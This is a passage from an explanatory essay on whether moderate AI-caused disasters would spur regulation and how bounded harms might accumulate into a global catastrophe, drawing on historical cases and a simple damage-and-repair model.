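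Public reaction to a cyberattack may depend more on how it affects daily life than on the technical achievement. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours, but few people outside the country remember it. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and queues at American petrol stations made the attack national news. Neither attack relied on modern AI. If similar attacks become slightly worse each year, people may get used to them without deciding that something has changed. If a hostile government is responsible, people will probably direct most of their anger at it.

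### The more hopeful view

History gives some reason to expect a better response. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, and in 1938 it passed one that required companies to show a new drug was safe before selling it. The death toll was at the very bottom of the intermediate range, but the cause was easy to prove and Congress already had a bill under consideration.

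An event may not need to kill anyone to prompt stricter safety measures. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania caused no confirmed deaths, yet American regulators tightened their rules on training, equipment and emergency planning. The Hugging Face breach, which also killed nobody, helped push OpenAI to tighten its safety practices. OpenAI disclosed its role within a week of Hugging Face's first announcement, so identifying AI as the cause took far less time than it would in a pandemic.

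There may also be several chances. If each of five incidents had an independent 12.5% chance of producing a strong response, at least one would do so with a probability of

1 − 0.875^5 = 49%

The incidents would not be independent, because a public that has ignored four may be more likely to ignore the fifth. But earlier incidents can also make a strong response to a later one easier, because they give researchers time to collect evidence and draft laws.

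Optimists and pessimists disagree partly because they have different ideas of what a response has to achieve. Drug companies could keep selling medicines after 1938 as long as they tested them, and the nuclear industry could keep running its reactors. Comparable measures for AI would include mandatory incident reports, outside tests and limits on a model's access to critical systems, and a moderate disaster might be enough to produce them. These measures would fall far short for people who think the world must stop developing more powerful AI altogether. Governments would have to enforce a halt across borders and against strong commercial and military interests, and the same disaster might not lead them to do so.

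Relying on either would be risky. An intermediate catastrophe kills people whether or not anyone learns from it, and the policies that would make a good response possible have to exist before it happens.

### How bounded harms could add up to a global one

Intermediate catastrophes could also lead to a global one. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI risks, such as a sudden takeover, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

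Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a related argument in three steps. First, AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, wider access to weapons, accidents and unemployment. Second, these harms will interact and do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Third, the total damage will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

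None of the individual harms has to be enormous. Bales gives the example of WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, far below the $1 billion threshold for an intermediate-scale catastrophe. The same attack during an epidemic could delay treatment when hospitals were already full. If disinformation had also persuaded people to distrust official advice, more of them would be ill.

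Bales assumes that power stays divided among many governments and companies, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that AI agents do not pursue their goals without limit. The argument does not require a misaligned system trying to take over, so it is relevant even to people who find takeover far-fetched. The scenario could still lead to a global catastrophe even if a developer prevented takeover completely.

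The main objection is that societies recover. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people without ending European civilisation. Japan and West Germany rebuilt within a few decades of the Second World War, and the world economy was larger in 2021 than before COVID-19. If people repair the damage from one disaster before the next arrives, bounded harms do not accumulate.

A simple model shows when this objection works. Suppose that each disaster does 10 points of damage, and that society repairs half of its outstanding damage every year and collapses if that damage passes 60 points. With one disaster a year, the damage never exceeds 20 points. With four a year, it passes 60 in the fifth year, because society has less time to recover between disasters.

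Slower repair has a similar effect. If society repairs only 10% of the damage each year, even one disaster a year pushes the damage past 60 points at the ninth disaster. Interactions between harms matter most here, because a government that has lost its communications, its tax revenue or the public's trust will find it harder to repair anything else.

Past recoveries also depended on help from places that were still intact. American aid helped rebuild western Europe after the Second World War. New Orleans could get help from the rest of the United States after Hurricane Katrina, but its population is still well below what it was before the storm. Disasters that hit many countries at once would leave fewer places able to help. Some harms, such as the spread of a weapon design or the rise of a government that uses AI surveillance to stay in power, may never go away by themselves.

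Still, to answer the recovery objection, supporters of the accumulation argument would have to show that AI will cause disasters faster than people can adapt, or that it will damage the institutions that organise the recovery. Bales aims only to show that the scenario is plausible enough to study, and does not estimate its probability. He also deliberately concentrates on cases in which AI's harms outweigh its benefits. If AI also helps people design vaccines, repair software and rebuild power grids more quickly, the repair rate in the model would rise along with the number of disasters.
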